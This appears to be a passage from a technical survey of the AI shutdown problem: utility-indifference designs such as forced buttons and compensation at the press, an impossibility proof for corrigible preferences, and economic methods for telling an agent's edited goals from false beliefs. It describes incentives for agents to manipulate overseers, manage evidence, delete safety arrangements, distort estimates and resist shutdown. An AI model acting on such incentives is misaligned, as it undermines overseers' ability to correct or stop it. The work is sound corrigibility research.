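Soares and colleagues suggested that reasoning about what an act would cause, instead of conditioning on no press, might stop the agent from managing the news. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes a hidden mechanism that could do this. With a tiny probability ε it jams the button so that nobody can press it, and with the same probability it presses the button automatically. Otherwise it does nothing. The agent gets w · U_N if the mechanism jams the button, (1 − w) · U_S if the mechanism presses it, and nothing in all other cases. Its expected utility is

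ε · (w · E[U_N | do(unpressed); a] + (1 − w) · E[U_S | do(pressed); a])

This is the formula for the pair of subagents from earlier, with w set by the designer instead of by bargaining. In the coin example, forcing the button to be unpressed leaves the chance of heads at one half, so the agent no longer gains anything from the arm. In the worlds the agent cares about, physical force on the button has no effect, so the agent has no reason to press or guard it. Taylor expects the agent to gather resources and put off important decisions until it sees whether somebody has pressed the button.

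Carey and Everitt find that this design also improves on the 2015 one by giving the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. The agent avoids building subagents that can't be shut down, because half of its calculation (if w is one half) concerns worlds where the button is pressed.

But Taylor found a new incentive to manipulate people. Suppose people try to press the button, find it jammed, and shut the agent down with bombs instead. This lowers U_N in exactly the worlds where the agent cares about U_N, so the agent gains by preventing people who find the button jammed from using bombs, for example through psychological manipulation. The button might jam only once in a million times, but a jam carries a weight of w in the agent's plans. Telling people never to use bombs if the button fails would remove the incentive, but Taylor calls this solution "brittle and unrealistic".

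The design that ties compensation to a random fault has the same problem, because that agent plans for the fault whenever somebody presses the button. Both designs remove the link between what people want and what the button does, and the button is useful because of that link.

Carey and Everitt call overseers *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever, given the information available to them, stopping the agent would be better than letting it continue. Neither kind of indifference guarantees vigilance without the extra assumption that indifferent agents leave overseers vigilant. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm lets the agent pursue its goal only through policies under which overseers stay vigilant, a shutdown request always works, and shutting down does no harm.

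The definition of vigilance is hard to apply because it refers to the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximise it. They suggest approximations, such as training an agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or having other AI systems debate them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for modifying any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown requests, but the method relies on the goal itself to give the agent reason to keep people informed and make shutdown harmless.

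### Compensation calculated at the press

The remaining repair delays the compensation until somebody presses the button, when more is known. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* shows why the timing matters. A casino attendant has hidden a coin under a cloth. A blue box contains $100 if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. A gambler will get the blue box unless somebody presses a button, which would replace it with a red box containing $50. Both boxes are worth $50 on average, so at first the gambler doesn't care about the button. Once the attendant removes the cloth, the gambler wants somebody to press the button if the coin shows tails, and wants to prevent that if it shows heads.

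If the attendant filled the red box at the moment of the press with whatever the blue box then contained, the gambler would have no reason to interfere before or after seeing the coin. The London walker's payment works this way, since it depends on where he is when somebody presses.

The calculation must account for everything the button press reveals, including facts the agent hasn't seen. In a comment on Armstrong's blog post *Double indifference is better indifference*, Taylor imagines an AI that builds a subagent and goes to sleep. The subagent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, each number equally likely, and can turn each unit into a paperclip. It can also press a button that changes the original AI's goal from paperclips to staples, and it can make 42 staples however much material it has.

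If the subagent never presses the button, the AI expects 5.5 paperclips. Suppose instead that the AI programs it to press the button when it gets 5 units or fewer. When the button stays unpressed, the subagent makes 8 paperclips on average. If the compensation makes a press worth as much as the average unpressed case, the AI's expected utility is

½ × 8 + ½ × (42 + 8 − 42) = 8

The sleeping AI manages the news through a subagent that knows more than it does. Armstrong replied that pressing the button should start a process with a small chance of failing, and that the compensation should equal what the AI would get if somebody pressed the button and the process failed. After a press, the subagent has 3 units on average, so the AI expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 3 = 5.5 and gains nothing from the scheme. Armstrong and O'Rourke's payment at the moment of change also avoids the problem, because it starts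 from the agent's history just after the press, which includes what the press reveals.

The compensation still depends on an estimate, and the agent may be able to change how it makes estimates. Before an expected press, it would gain by making itself overestimate what it could have achieved under the old goal and underestimate what it will achieve under the new one. Armstrong proposed a second layer of compensation that cancels any gain from changing the estimator. This layer is unnecessary if, according to each estimator, the next one's estimates will equal its own on average, but an agent that changes its estimator to increase its compensation would violate that condition.

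Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that their compensatory reward is unstable. It subtracts the reward the agent will get under the new goal, so the agent loses nothing by deleting the arrangement before the change. They suggest subtracting slightly less, which leaves the agent a small stake in the new goal.

The table shows what each design rewards the agent for influencing.

| Design | Whether anyone presses | Correlation with bad news | Its own observations | The overseers' evidence |
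|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward for shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a false signal counts as a press | Yes, to cause, prevent or time a press |
| Compensation tied to the press | No | Yes | Yes, if a false signal counts as a press | Yes, to time a press |
| Compensation tied to a fault | Only if its normal goal depends on the press | No | Yes, if a false reading counts as a fault | Yes, to stop people resisting after a fault |
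| Payment at the moment of change | Only if its normal goal depends on the press | No, if the payment reflects what the press reveals | Yes, to distort its estimates | Only if its normal goal depends on the press |
| Forced button | No | No | No | Yes, to stop people resisting after a jam |

The phrase "only if its normal goal depends on the press" covers cases where the agent has a bet on the press. Suppose an agent that gets its payment at the moment of change holds a ticket that pays $1 if nobody presses the button, and correctly values it at $0.60. It would pay up to $0.40 to talk the manager out of pressing. The 2015 agent would pay nothing for this, but only because it overvalues the ticket at $1.

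### The courier and the two kingdoms

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that this trade-off is unavoidable. It considers two conditions on an agent with a utility function U and an event P.

An agent satisfies the *sane pure bets* condition if, whenever two acts make P equally likely, it prefers the one with higher expected utility. It satisfies the *weak indifference* condition if it prefers one act to another whenever the first has higher expected utility both given P and given not-P. An agent that violates weak indifference will sometimes accept a worse result in both cases to make the better case more likely.

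One example is enough for the proof. Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one will win. An agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges a small fee to carry a bet against the country he visits. He is also an eloquent pacifist who will urge its king to surrender, so the country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning.

| Act | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
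|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN: go to Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS: go to Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS: go to Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN: go to Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two conditions then require four preferences:

1. NS over NN. The chances of victory are the same and the expected utility is higher, so this follows from sane pure bets.
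2. SS over NS. SS is better by 0.1 whichever country wins, so this follows from weak indifference.
3. SN over SS, from sane pure bets again.
4. NN over SN, because NN is better by 0.1 whichever country wins.

The listed preferences form a cycle from NN to NS to SS to SN and back to NN. No utility function can represent them, and whichever act the agent picks, it prefers another.

The argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. With a 10% chance of victory for the country the courier visits, any fee above 0 and below 0.8 gives the same circle. The argument also works for any utility function that values at least two outcomes differently, because those outcomes can be the results of the bets.

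The post derives weak indifference from a more modest condition, that the agent is *indifferent* between two acts if they have equal utility given P and equal utility given not-P. Without this derivation, weak indifference may look too strong, since designers mainly want an agent that doesn't care how likely P is. Suppose act A is better than act B in both cases, and let act C have A's utilities in each case but B's probability of P. C has higher expected utility than B and the same chance of P, so by sane pure bets the agent prefers C to B. By the modest condition, it is indifferent between A and C, so it must prefer A to B.

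Each design gives up one of the conditions. Here, Northland's victory stands for "nobody presses the button". The 2015 agent looks only at the column for Northland's victory and picks NN. A forced-button agent with equal weights averages the two utility columns and is indifferent between NN and SS. Both agents have a true expected utility of 0.1. An agent with no safety edit picks NS or SN and gets 0.8, but it chooses that act partly for its effect on the war.

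### Which condition to give up

Some replies reject the requirement of sane pure bets. A commenter on the proof suggests that the agent should care only about what happens when a certain switch is on. This removes the circle, and the commenter doesn't want an AI to plan for good results for itself after shutdown anyway. The reply was that such an agent would bet at absurd odds that nobody will press the button, as the 2015 agent does. Whether this is tolerable depends on who can offer the agent bets.

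Another commenter argues that sane pure bets is undesirable in itself. Suppose an AI aims to raise human intelligence. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that makes people more intelligent and also makes them love the AI. The chance that somebody presses the button is close to zero in both cases, and the virus works faster, so an agent that satisfies sane pure bets would choose the virus. The commenter proposes a weighted sum of forced-button utilities instead, but the virus is still faster when the button is forced to stay unpressed, so the agent would still choose it unless the shutdown utility counted against it. The example concerns the overseers' evidence and values, which neither condition protects.

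A third commenter proposes tossing a coin between NS and SN. The toss has an expected utility of 0.8, gives each country an even chance of winning, and is worth 0.8 whichever country wins. No act has an expected utility above 0.8, so none can beat the toss in both cases. An agent that can randomise therefore has an option it can defend under both conditions. But its preferences among the original four acts still form a cycle, and if NS were worth slightly more than SN, an even toss would no longer maximise expected utility.

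The agent can also be given incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of acts it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) favours this approach, along with utilities in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. It treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the agent's task. Another proposal of this kind uses agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. These agents have no preference between a long run and a short one, so they don't try to extend their own operation.

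Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that reasoning separately about each length resembles a bad argument for not paying taxes. Whether or not the tax authorities jail you, you will have more money if you don't pay, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Weak indifference is open to the same objection, because SS beats NS in both cases but has only an eighth of NS's expected utility.

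Thorstad's example comes from small simulated worlds in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins. In one, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent usually presses it and collects more coins. An agent trained to be neutral about the length of a run chooses each length half the time, even if the longer run offers a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad calls the loss of coins a "safety tax" and doubts that the evidence of shutdown-resistance justifies it. But the designers wanted an agent that doesn't extend its own run, so the loss counts against the design only where people would have approved of a longer run.

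The other replies reject indifference. One commenter says that corrigible agents should want to shut down if their users want them to. Thorstad makes a similar point with a dog that has something disgusting in its mouth. The dog would rather eat the thing than drop it, but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would do harm. An agent that cares about harm, or about respecting people's wishes, may prefer to shut down once asked.

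As another commenter points out, such an agent has an interest in what its users want. If it would rather keep running, it can make itself useful or mislead people about how useful it is. It therefore has an incentive to manipulate the overseers' evidence instead of the button. A request is also informative only to an agent that is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the set of reward functions an agent considers possible can remove its incentive to obey. An agent that has ruled out the users' real objection will treat their request as a mistake. Design errors of this kind are among the main reasons for having a button.

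## Finding out whether an agent's goals or its beliefs were changed

In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen describes a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people find belts uncomfortable, the government should redesign them. If people think that only reckless drivers crash, it should run an information campaign. To choose between the two, the government has to know whether tastes or beliefs are keeping people from wearing belts.

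Two warehouse agents pose the same problem. The *weighted agent* gives an inspection its true probability of 0.2 and puts a weight of 4 on it. The *mistaken agent* has the original goals but gives an inspection a probability of 0.5. Both will pay up to $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if an inspector comes. The price shows only that the weight multiplied by the odds of an inspection equals 1. An examiner who learns either the weight or the odds can therefore work out the other. Savage's postulates can't determine either number, because both agents satisfy them. Tsakas quotes Savage, who admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Economists have since proposed several kinds of extra data to solve it.

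### Stipulating the odds

Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, combine an agent's actual choices with the choices it indicates it would make if the states had stipulated probabilities. The two sets of preferences must be consistent with each other.

Suppose an examiner asks both warehouse agents to choose as if the chance of an inspection were one half. If they comply, the mistaken agent will pay up to $0.50 for the inspection ticket, as before. The weighted agent will pay up to

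(0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = $0.80

The agent bets at odds of 4 to 1 when the stipulated odds are 1 to 1, so its weight is 4. Without the stipulation, it bets at 1 to 1. Dividing those odds by 4 gives 1 to 4, so the probability it actually assigns is 0.2.

The examiner could get the same answer by watching when the agents prepare. The mistaken agent prepares at any stipulated probability above 0.4, and the weighted agent prepares at any above 1/7. In odds, these thresholds are 2 to 3 and 1 to 6, which differ by a factor of 4.

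All this depends on the agent setting aside its own belief. The last column below shows a mistaken agent that does so only partly, choosing as if the probability were midway between the stipulated figure and its own estimate of 0.5.

| Stipulated probability | Most the weighted agent pays | Most the mistaken agent pays | Most it pays if it half complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.31 | $0.10 | $0.30 |
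| 0.2 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.35 |
| 0.5 | $0.80 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

An examiner who stipulated only 0.1 would infer that the half-compliant agent had a weight of 3.9 and a belief of 0.21, and would wrongly conclude that someone had changed its goals. An examiner who stipulated only 0.5 would correctly infer a weight of 1 and a belief of 0.5. The agent's choices look orderly under either stipulation alone.

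Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, found that the belief inferred using the 1983 axioms can vary with an auxiliary probability that the examiner must choose arbitrarily. They also found that an older set of axioms, by Karni and Schmeidler, guarantees a unique belief.

### Lotteries over prizes and states

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, ask the agent to compare lotteries in which each result is a prize together with a state. Their example is a football fan who can watch a match in an open stadium or at home on television. Before hearing the forecast, he can say what he would do if it gave a 15% chance of rain, which is a choice under stipulated odds. But he also has to compare lotteries that give rain different probabilities, such as watching in the stadium when rain is certain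 and watching at home when sunshine is certain.

The extra comparisons link the fan's preferences under different stipulated probabilities, because her preferences over all these lotteries have to satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. The half-compliant agent's preferences would violate these axioms, because its apparent weight changes with the stipulated probability.

The warehouse example included one such comparison. The original agent would give up a quiet day's shipping for a two-thirds chance of passing an inspection. The weighted agent would do so for a one-in-six chance, because a sixth of 24 is 4.

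Write u(s, x) for the utilities that fit the agent's preferences over prize-state lotteries. These contain no beliefs of its own, because each lottery specifies how likely every state is. Write w(s, x) for the numbers that fit its actual choices, in which probability and utility are still multiplied together. Karni and Schmeidler's consistency axiom says that, within any state the agent's choices don't ignore, both sets of preferences rank lotteries over prizes in the same way. The two sets of numbers can then differ only in their scale and zero within that state:

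w(s, x) = c(s) · u(s, x) + d(s)

The agent's probability for state s is c(s) divided by the sum of c over all states. Only gaps between utilities matter here, so the warehouse calculation needs one gap per state from each source.

| | Weighted agent | Mistaken agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between pass and fail, from actual choices | 3 | 3 |
| Gap between full and wasted day, from actual choices | 2 | 2 |
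| Gap between pass and fail, from the lotteries | 24 | 6 |
| Gap between full and wasted day, from the lotteries | 4 | 4 |
| c(inspection) | 3/24 = 0.125 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| c(no inspection) | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| **Probability of an inspection** | **0.2** | **0.5** |

The lotteries can also distinguish effective disbelief from real disbelief. If a designer multiplies the no-inspection column by zero, the agent ignores quiet days in its actual choices. In a lottery that stipulates a quiet day, it is also indifferent between shipping orders and wasting the day. An agent that had the original goals but believed quiet days were impossible would prefer to ship the orders in that lottery.

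The examiner still can't recover the first agent's probability of 0.8 for a quiet day, because both gaps are zero and c(s) would be zero divided by zero. Karni and Schmeidler give a similar example in which the probability of a state could be any number from 0 up to but not including 1. But their method determines the relative probabilities of the states in which the agent cares what it gets. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalises the theorem, also limits uniqueness to a subset of the states.

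The weak point is that many of these comparisons don't correspond to any choice. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli asks what it would mean for Mr Smith to prefer "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed". A choice between them would treat his wife's survival and her death as both certain at once. Karni and Schmeidler concede that it is "hard to imagine an actual situation involving this kind of choice", but reply that people sometimes reveal such preferences. A passenger who cancels a flight in bad weather and travels by land changes the probabilities of how long he will live and shows which he prefers.

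### Agents that can influence the event

The passenger makes a real choice because he can affect how likely the event is. Since 1961, Jacques Drèze had been trying to get the missing data from this kind of influence. His observer sees the agent's bets but not what the agent does to affect their results. In his best-known example, an archer who is offered $100 for missing a target has a reason to miss on purpose, so his bets don't directly show how well he thinks he can shoot.

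Influence can still reveal the weight. Suppose the warehouse agents have the telephone again, and that a call raises the true chance of an inspection from 0.2 to 0.6. To keep things simple, suppose they care only about money. The examiner offers them contracts that pay x dollars if an inspector comes and y dollars otherwise, and can't see whether they make the call. The weighted agent values a contract at the larger of

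0.2 × 4x + 0.8 × y, if it doesn't call

0.6 × 4x + 0.4 × y, if it does

The agent will give up $1 of y for an extra dollar of x when it doesn't plan to call, and $6 when it does. The examiner sees this exchange rate jump from 1 to 6 where the two expressions are equal, at y = 4x. At that point the agent doesn't care whether an inspector comes, so a dollar must be worth four times as much to it on an inspection day. Dividing both exchange rates by 4 gives odds of an inspection of 1 to 4 and 6 to 4, or probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6.

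The mistaken agent's odds are four times too high whether or not it calls, so it has the same two exchange rates. But its rate jumps where y equals x. (If an agent also got a fixed bonus for any inspection, the jump would move, but y would still have to rise by the weight times any increase in x.)

Drèze and Rustichini prove a representation theorem for agents with this kind of influence. They write that an agent's beliefs and utilities are unique if and only if it thinks it can influence the probability of every state. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives a counterexample to this uniqueness claim with three states. In a warehouse version, a fire inspector comes, a hygiene inspector comes, or nobody comes. The agent can make inspections more or less likely, but the two kinds of inspection stay equally likely.

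| | Fire inspector | Nobody | Hygiene inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without a call | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Probability with a call | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Worth of a dollar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Alternative:* probability without a call | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *Alternative:* probability with a call | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| *Alternative:* worth of a dollar | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

In every column, the probability times the worth of a dollar is the same under the alternative as under the original, so no bet could distinguish them, even though the agent influences every state. The answer is unique only if the agent can bring about as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states. Here there are three states, and the agent can bring about at most two such distributions. Letting the examiner see the telephone, as in Karni's later models, wouldn't help here.

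Baccelli's second objection applies even when the answer is unique. The method recovers a set of probabilities, one for each action the agent might take. Someone consulting an expert wants to know how likely the event is if the expert doesn't interfere, and an observer who can't see the actions has no principled way to pick that number from the set. In the telephone example, the observer recovers 0.2 and 0.6 without learning which is the chance if nobody interferes.

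The method also requires the agent to have some influence over the events in question. Drèze and Rustichini accept that it doesn't work for events like the weather. It wouldn't work for Mr Smith either, because he can't affect the outcome of his wife's operation.

### Agents that hold several probabilities at once

Baccelli shows that an observer who sees only bets cannot distinguish an agent with the simplest kind of hidden influence from one that has no influence but considers several probabilities and judges each bet by the most favourable one. In both cases the exchange rate jumps, and the weight can be inferred from the jump. Mononen shows that many other departures from expected utility have the same effect.

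His simplest case is a person buying health insurance who has no idea how likely an injury is and judges every policy by the worst probability. This person buys enough cover to make being injured with the payout just as good as being healthy without it. The size of the policy therefore shows which amount of money when injured is as good for them as the amount they have when healthy.

Suppose the weighted warehouse agent thinks the chance of an inspection is between 0.1 and 0.3, and judges each contract by whichever of those two figures makes it look worse. If y is more than four times x, an inspection is the worse outcome, so the agent uses 0.3 and will give up (0.3 × 4) / 0.7 = $1.71 of y for an extra dollar of x. If y is less than four times x, it uses 0.1 and will give up only $0.44. The exchange rate again jumps where y is four times x, and dividing the two rates by 4 gives odds of an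 inspection of 3 to 7 and 1 to 9.

No false belief could reproduce these choices. An agent with the original goals that judged contracts this way would have its jump where y equals x, whatever range of probabilities it considered. The equivalence fails for the same reason it failed with the telephone. The average weight changes with the probability, from 1.3 when the probability is 0.1 to 1.9 when it is 0.3, so it no longer divides out.

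Mononen proves that, for a broad family of models, beliefs are identifiable exactly when the agent's uncertainty is "full-dimensional". This means that the agent's set of probabilities leaves some doubt about the relative likelihood of every pair of states, and that no fixed equation ties the probabilities together, such as the one for the two kinds of inspector. He calls the failure of identification under expected utility a "knife-edge case". He also argues that Drèze's identification theorems are incorrect as stated, because they aren't limited to the smallest set of probabilities that fits the choices.

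The result has limited use for the agents in Armstrong's proposals, which assign each event a single probability and maximise expected utility. It also fails for any event whose probability the agent is sure of, even if the agent is unsure of the probabilities of other events. But building an agent to be cautious about ambiguous odds would make it easier for an examiner to discover a weight.

### Proxy events

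Tsakas proposes a method that works for ordinary expected-utility maximisers who have no influence over the event. It uses a second event, a *proxy*, that is correlated with the first but doesn't matter to the agent in itself.

In his example of the wife with the paralysed husband, the husband takes part in a trial of a drug that may help him recover. She knows he had a 50% chance of getting the drug instead of a placebo, but not which he got. The examiner asks her how likely it is that he had the drug given that he recovers, and how likely it is given that he doesn't. She gets paid for the accuracy of her first answer only if he recovers, and for the accuracy of her second only if he doesn't. Money may be worth far more to her if he recovers, but this affects every payment for the first answer equally, so she has no reason to distort it.

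Suppose she says 0.8 and 0.4. Her probability r of his recovery must then satisfy

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

so r is 0.25. That figure takes the trial into account. She gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to his having had the placebo and recovering, and 0.5 to his having had the placebo. Her probability of recovery without the drug is therefore 0.1, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned a trial. As before, her attitude to the insurance then implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

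The method makes four assumptions:

- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care whether he had the drug.
- Some result of the proxy, here the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged.
- Her own probability that he had the drug matches the published 50%.
- The proxy gives enough information about the original event. With two states, this just means that the two are correlated.

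Her choices can test only the last of these, and only if the first is true. Tsakas compares the method to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption about one variable with a more plausible one about another. If one proxy seems doubtful, the examiner can look for a better one, such as a gene that affects recovery and is carried by half of all men.

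The examiner can also construct a proxy. Tsakas suggests filling an urn with a green ball for each expert who predicts recovery and a red ball for each who doesn't, then adding equal numbers of meaningless green and red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the wife its colour and what share of the balls of that colour stand for experts. The proxy is whether the drawn ball stands for an expert or is one of the meaningless ones.

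The method depends most on the third assumption, as the warehouse example shows. Suppose everyone knows that the inspectors' office is fully staffed on half of all days, and that inspectors are more likely to visit when it is. The weighted agent assigns full staffing a probability of 0.9 if an inspector comes and 0.4 if none does. Since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, the method correctly gives the agent a belief of 0.2 that an inspector will come, and therefore a weight of 4.

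A mistaken agent that knew the staffing figure might say 0.9 and 0.1, and the method would correctly return 0.5. But the false belief that has the same effect as a weight on every bet multiplies the odds on an inspection by 4 and leaves the agent's beliefs about what inspection days and quiet days are like unchanged. An agent with that belief therefore also says 0.9 and 0.4. It thinks the chance of full staffing is 0.65, but the examiner assumes it knows the published figure of 0.5, and so wrongly concludes that its beliefs are accurate and its goals have changed.

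Offering it bets on the staffing wouldn't expose the mistake. The weighted agent would also bet as if the chance were 0.65, because full staffing makes an inspection more likely and money is worth more to it on inspection days. The proxy method therefore exposes ordinary mistakes about inspections, but not a false belief that also distorts the agent's beliefs about everything correlated with them.

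Tsakas contrasts his approach with one by Jay Lu, who estimates the missing probability from how often people make each choice after seeing independent signals. Lu's method needs many observations, so it suits doctors or loan officers but not a wife asked about a single illness. An artificial agent would be easier to study this way, because an examiner can run copies of it on thousands of signals.

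### Whether choices could ever be enough

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli claims that when an agent has no influence over the events, any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices.

Some agents, like the downhearted husband, satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Even people who think the problem is unimportant agree that these agents' choices can't show whether their goals or their beliefs were changed.

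The second concerns agents whose tastes change from state to state. Suppose there are four states, in which x dollars are worth x, −x, √x and −√x to the agent. The agent wants more money in two states and less in the other two, and its attitude to risk also varies. Some theorists have tried to recover beliefs in such cases by weakening P3 and P4, but Baccelli knows of no result that covers this agent. He conjectures that none is possible in Savage's framework.

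He also points out that Savage's own assumption concerns more than the choices a person could face. Assuming that money is worth the same in every state means assuming that Mr Smith is indifferent between "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed", a choice nobody can ever offer him.

Baccelli later became more optimistic, arguing in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that some models of belief are less exposed to the problem than others, and that one can argue it is solved even for agents with no influence. Mononen's theorem is also a partial exception to the earlier claim, since it uses only ordinary choices, though the agent making them is not an expected-utility maximiser.

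A behaviourist can accept Baccelli's argument and reply, as the operationalist did about Savage's theorem, that predicting choices is enough. For the behaviourist, an answer about an impossible lottery is another piece of behaviour to predict. Baccelli rightly calls this reply a "non-starter" for anyone whose aim is to identify beliefs, but that won't persuade someone who thinks the aim is misguided.

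The telephone is a better answer to the behaviourist, because the weighted and mistaken agents choose differently once they have one. Behaviourists usually count what an agent *would* do in other circumstances as part of its behaviour, and by that standard the two agents behave differently even if nobody ever gives them a telephone.

### Examining an artificial agent

Economists can only observe people's choices or ask them questions. Someone examining an artificial agent can also copy it, reset it, change its inputs and look inside it. Each of these methods helps only if some further assumption is true.

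**Stipulated odds.** The examiner can announce that the chance of an inspection is one half and see what the agent pays for a ticket. This assumes the agent adopts the figure instead of treating it as evidence. A mistaken agent that thinks it has a private tip about the inspection will multiply the announced odds by 4, as it did with the expert forecast, and will pay $0.80, just as the weighted agent does. If the agent's program stores its final probability as a number, the examiner can avoid this problem by overwriting that number in a copy of the program.

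The examiner can also let a copy of the agent decide whether the inspector comes. Karni and Schmeidler's comparison between a guaranteed inspection and a guaranteed quiet day then becomes a real choice. This works only if the agent doesn't realise it is being tested, or behaves the same way if it does.

The simplest test is to ask the agent how likely an inspection is. If it answers honestly, a weighted agent will say 0.2 and a mistaken one will say 0.5. The examiner has to assume that the agent is honest and that it acts on the probability it reports.

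Paying for accuracy can make things worse. Under a quadratic scoring rule, the penalty is proportional to the square of the error. If the weighted agent reports r, its expected penalty is proportional to

0.2 × 4 × (1 − r)² + 0.8 × r²

which is smallest when r is 0.5. Tsakas shows that the rule rewards honesty only if money is worth the same in every state, and that almost all the standard ways of paying people for their beliefs have the same flaw. An examiner could pay in tokens that the weight doesn't affect, but would first have to know that the weight doesn't affect them.

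The same arithmetic applies to training. If developers train a network to predict inspections and weight errors on inspection days four times as heavily as other errors, it will learn to output a probability of 0.5. The weighting changes the network's forecast, even if the developers intended it to show which errors matter most.

**Source code.** If the program keeps separate tables of probabilities and utilities, the examiner can see which one contains the factor of 4. This assumes the tables are labelled correctly. A trader's spreadsheet, for example, may have a column headed "probability" that includes an adjustment for risk. To find out whether a number is a belief, the examiner has to see what else the program uses it for, such as answering questions or making decisions in which the weight should play no part. If the program stores only the products of probability and utility, the examiner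 can't separate the two by reading the code.

**Internal measurements.** A trained neural network has no labelled tables to read, but the examiner can train a second, simpler model, called a probe, to read a probability from the network's internal activity. If both agents' networks contain the information needed to calculate how often inspections actually happen, a probe trained to match that frequency may recover 0.2 from both, even though one agent acts on 0.5. A stronger test is to alter the activity that the probe reads and check whether the network's reports, preparations and bets all change as they would if its belief had changed. Experiments that implant false beliefs in language models raise a similar question about what they have changed.

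In 2018, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that an examiner can learn even less from behaviour alone without assuming that the agent is rational. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, models an agent as a reward function and a "planner", which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's beliefs, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who sees a warehouse agent prepare for inspections can therefore suppose that it wants to pass them, that it wants to fail them but plans badly, or that it wants nothing.

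Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out the implausible ones, because some of the most implausible are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the agent is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what it does. Another is that the agent has the opposite reward function and always picks the action that scores worst on it. They concluded that an observer needs assumptions about the agent's preferences or rationality that don't come from its behaviour.

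Researchers who infer beliefs and rewards together have had to make such assumptions. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine (2018) modelled people's mistakes as resulting from false beliefs about how their controls work. They first estimated those beliefs from tasks with known goals, then used them to infer people's goals in other tasks. An examiner could do this with the warehouse agent only if its stakes in some tasks were known not to vary with inspections.

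*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ran Wei and colleagues, 2023) estimates an expert's rewards and beliefs about the environment together, starting from an assumption about how accurate those beliefs are likely to be. An examiner who started by assuming that the warehouse agent probably knew how often inspectors came would conclude that someone had changed its goals, while one who assumed that it probably still had its original goals would conclude that someone had changed its beliefs. No number of bets on the inspection would reduce their disagreement.

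## Choosing whether to edit the goal or the belief

Armstrong proposed changing an AI's goals because he thought giving it false beliefs was dangerous. A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* objected that if both edits lead to the same behaviour in every case, it is very unlikely that one is safe and the other isn't. If editing the goals avoided a failure that false beliefs would cause, Armstrong should be able to describe a situation in which the two agents would act differently.

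Armstrong first pointed to the limiting case, in which the weight or the probability approaches zero. He thought an agent would be more dangerous if it concluded "I am in an impossible world" than if it concluded that it could not make its world better or worse. He then admitted that his real reason was a hunch: the proposals he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs all seemed to fail, so changing the goal "felt safer".

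If his hunch is right and the two agents behave alike, whatever ruined the false-belief proposals will also ruin the matching goal edit he proposes. For example, an agent that doesn't care what happens in worlds where somebody assassinated Kennedy will investigate the same conspiracies as an agent that is certain nobody assassinated him.

The two edits differ slightly in the limiting case, where the probability or weight is exactly zero. Suppose a designer wants the warehouse agent to ignore days without an inspection, and the agent then learns for certain that no inspector is coming. If the designer gave such days a probability of zero, updating on this news means dividing zero by zero. The theory doesn't determine what the agent does next, and its program might crash or produce an arbitrary number. If the designer instead multiplied the utilities on those days by zero, every act has an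 expected utility of zero. The designer can foresee this tie and add a rule for breaking it, such as doing nothing. With a probability or weight of one in a million instead of zero, both agents would go back to shipping orders.

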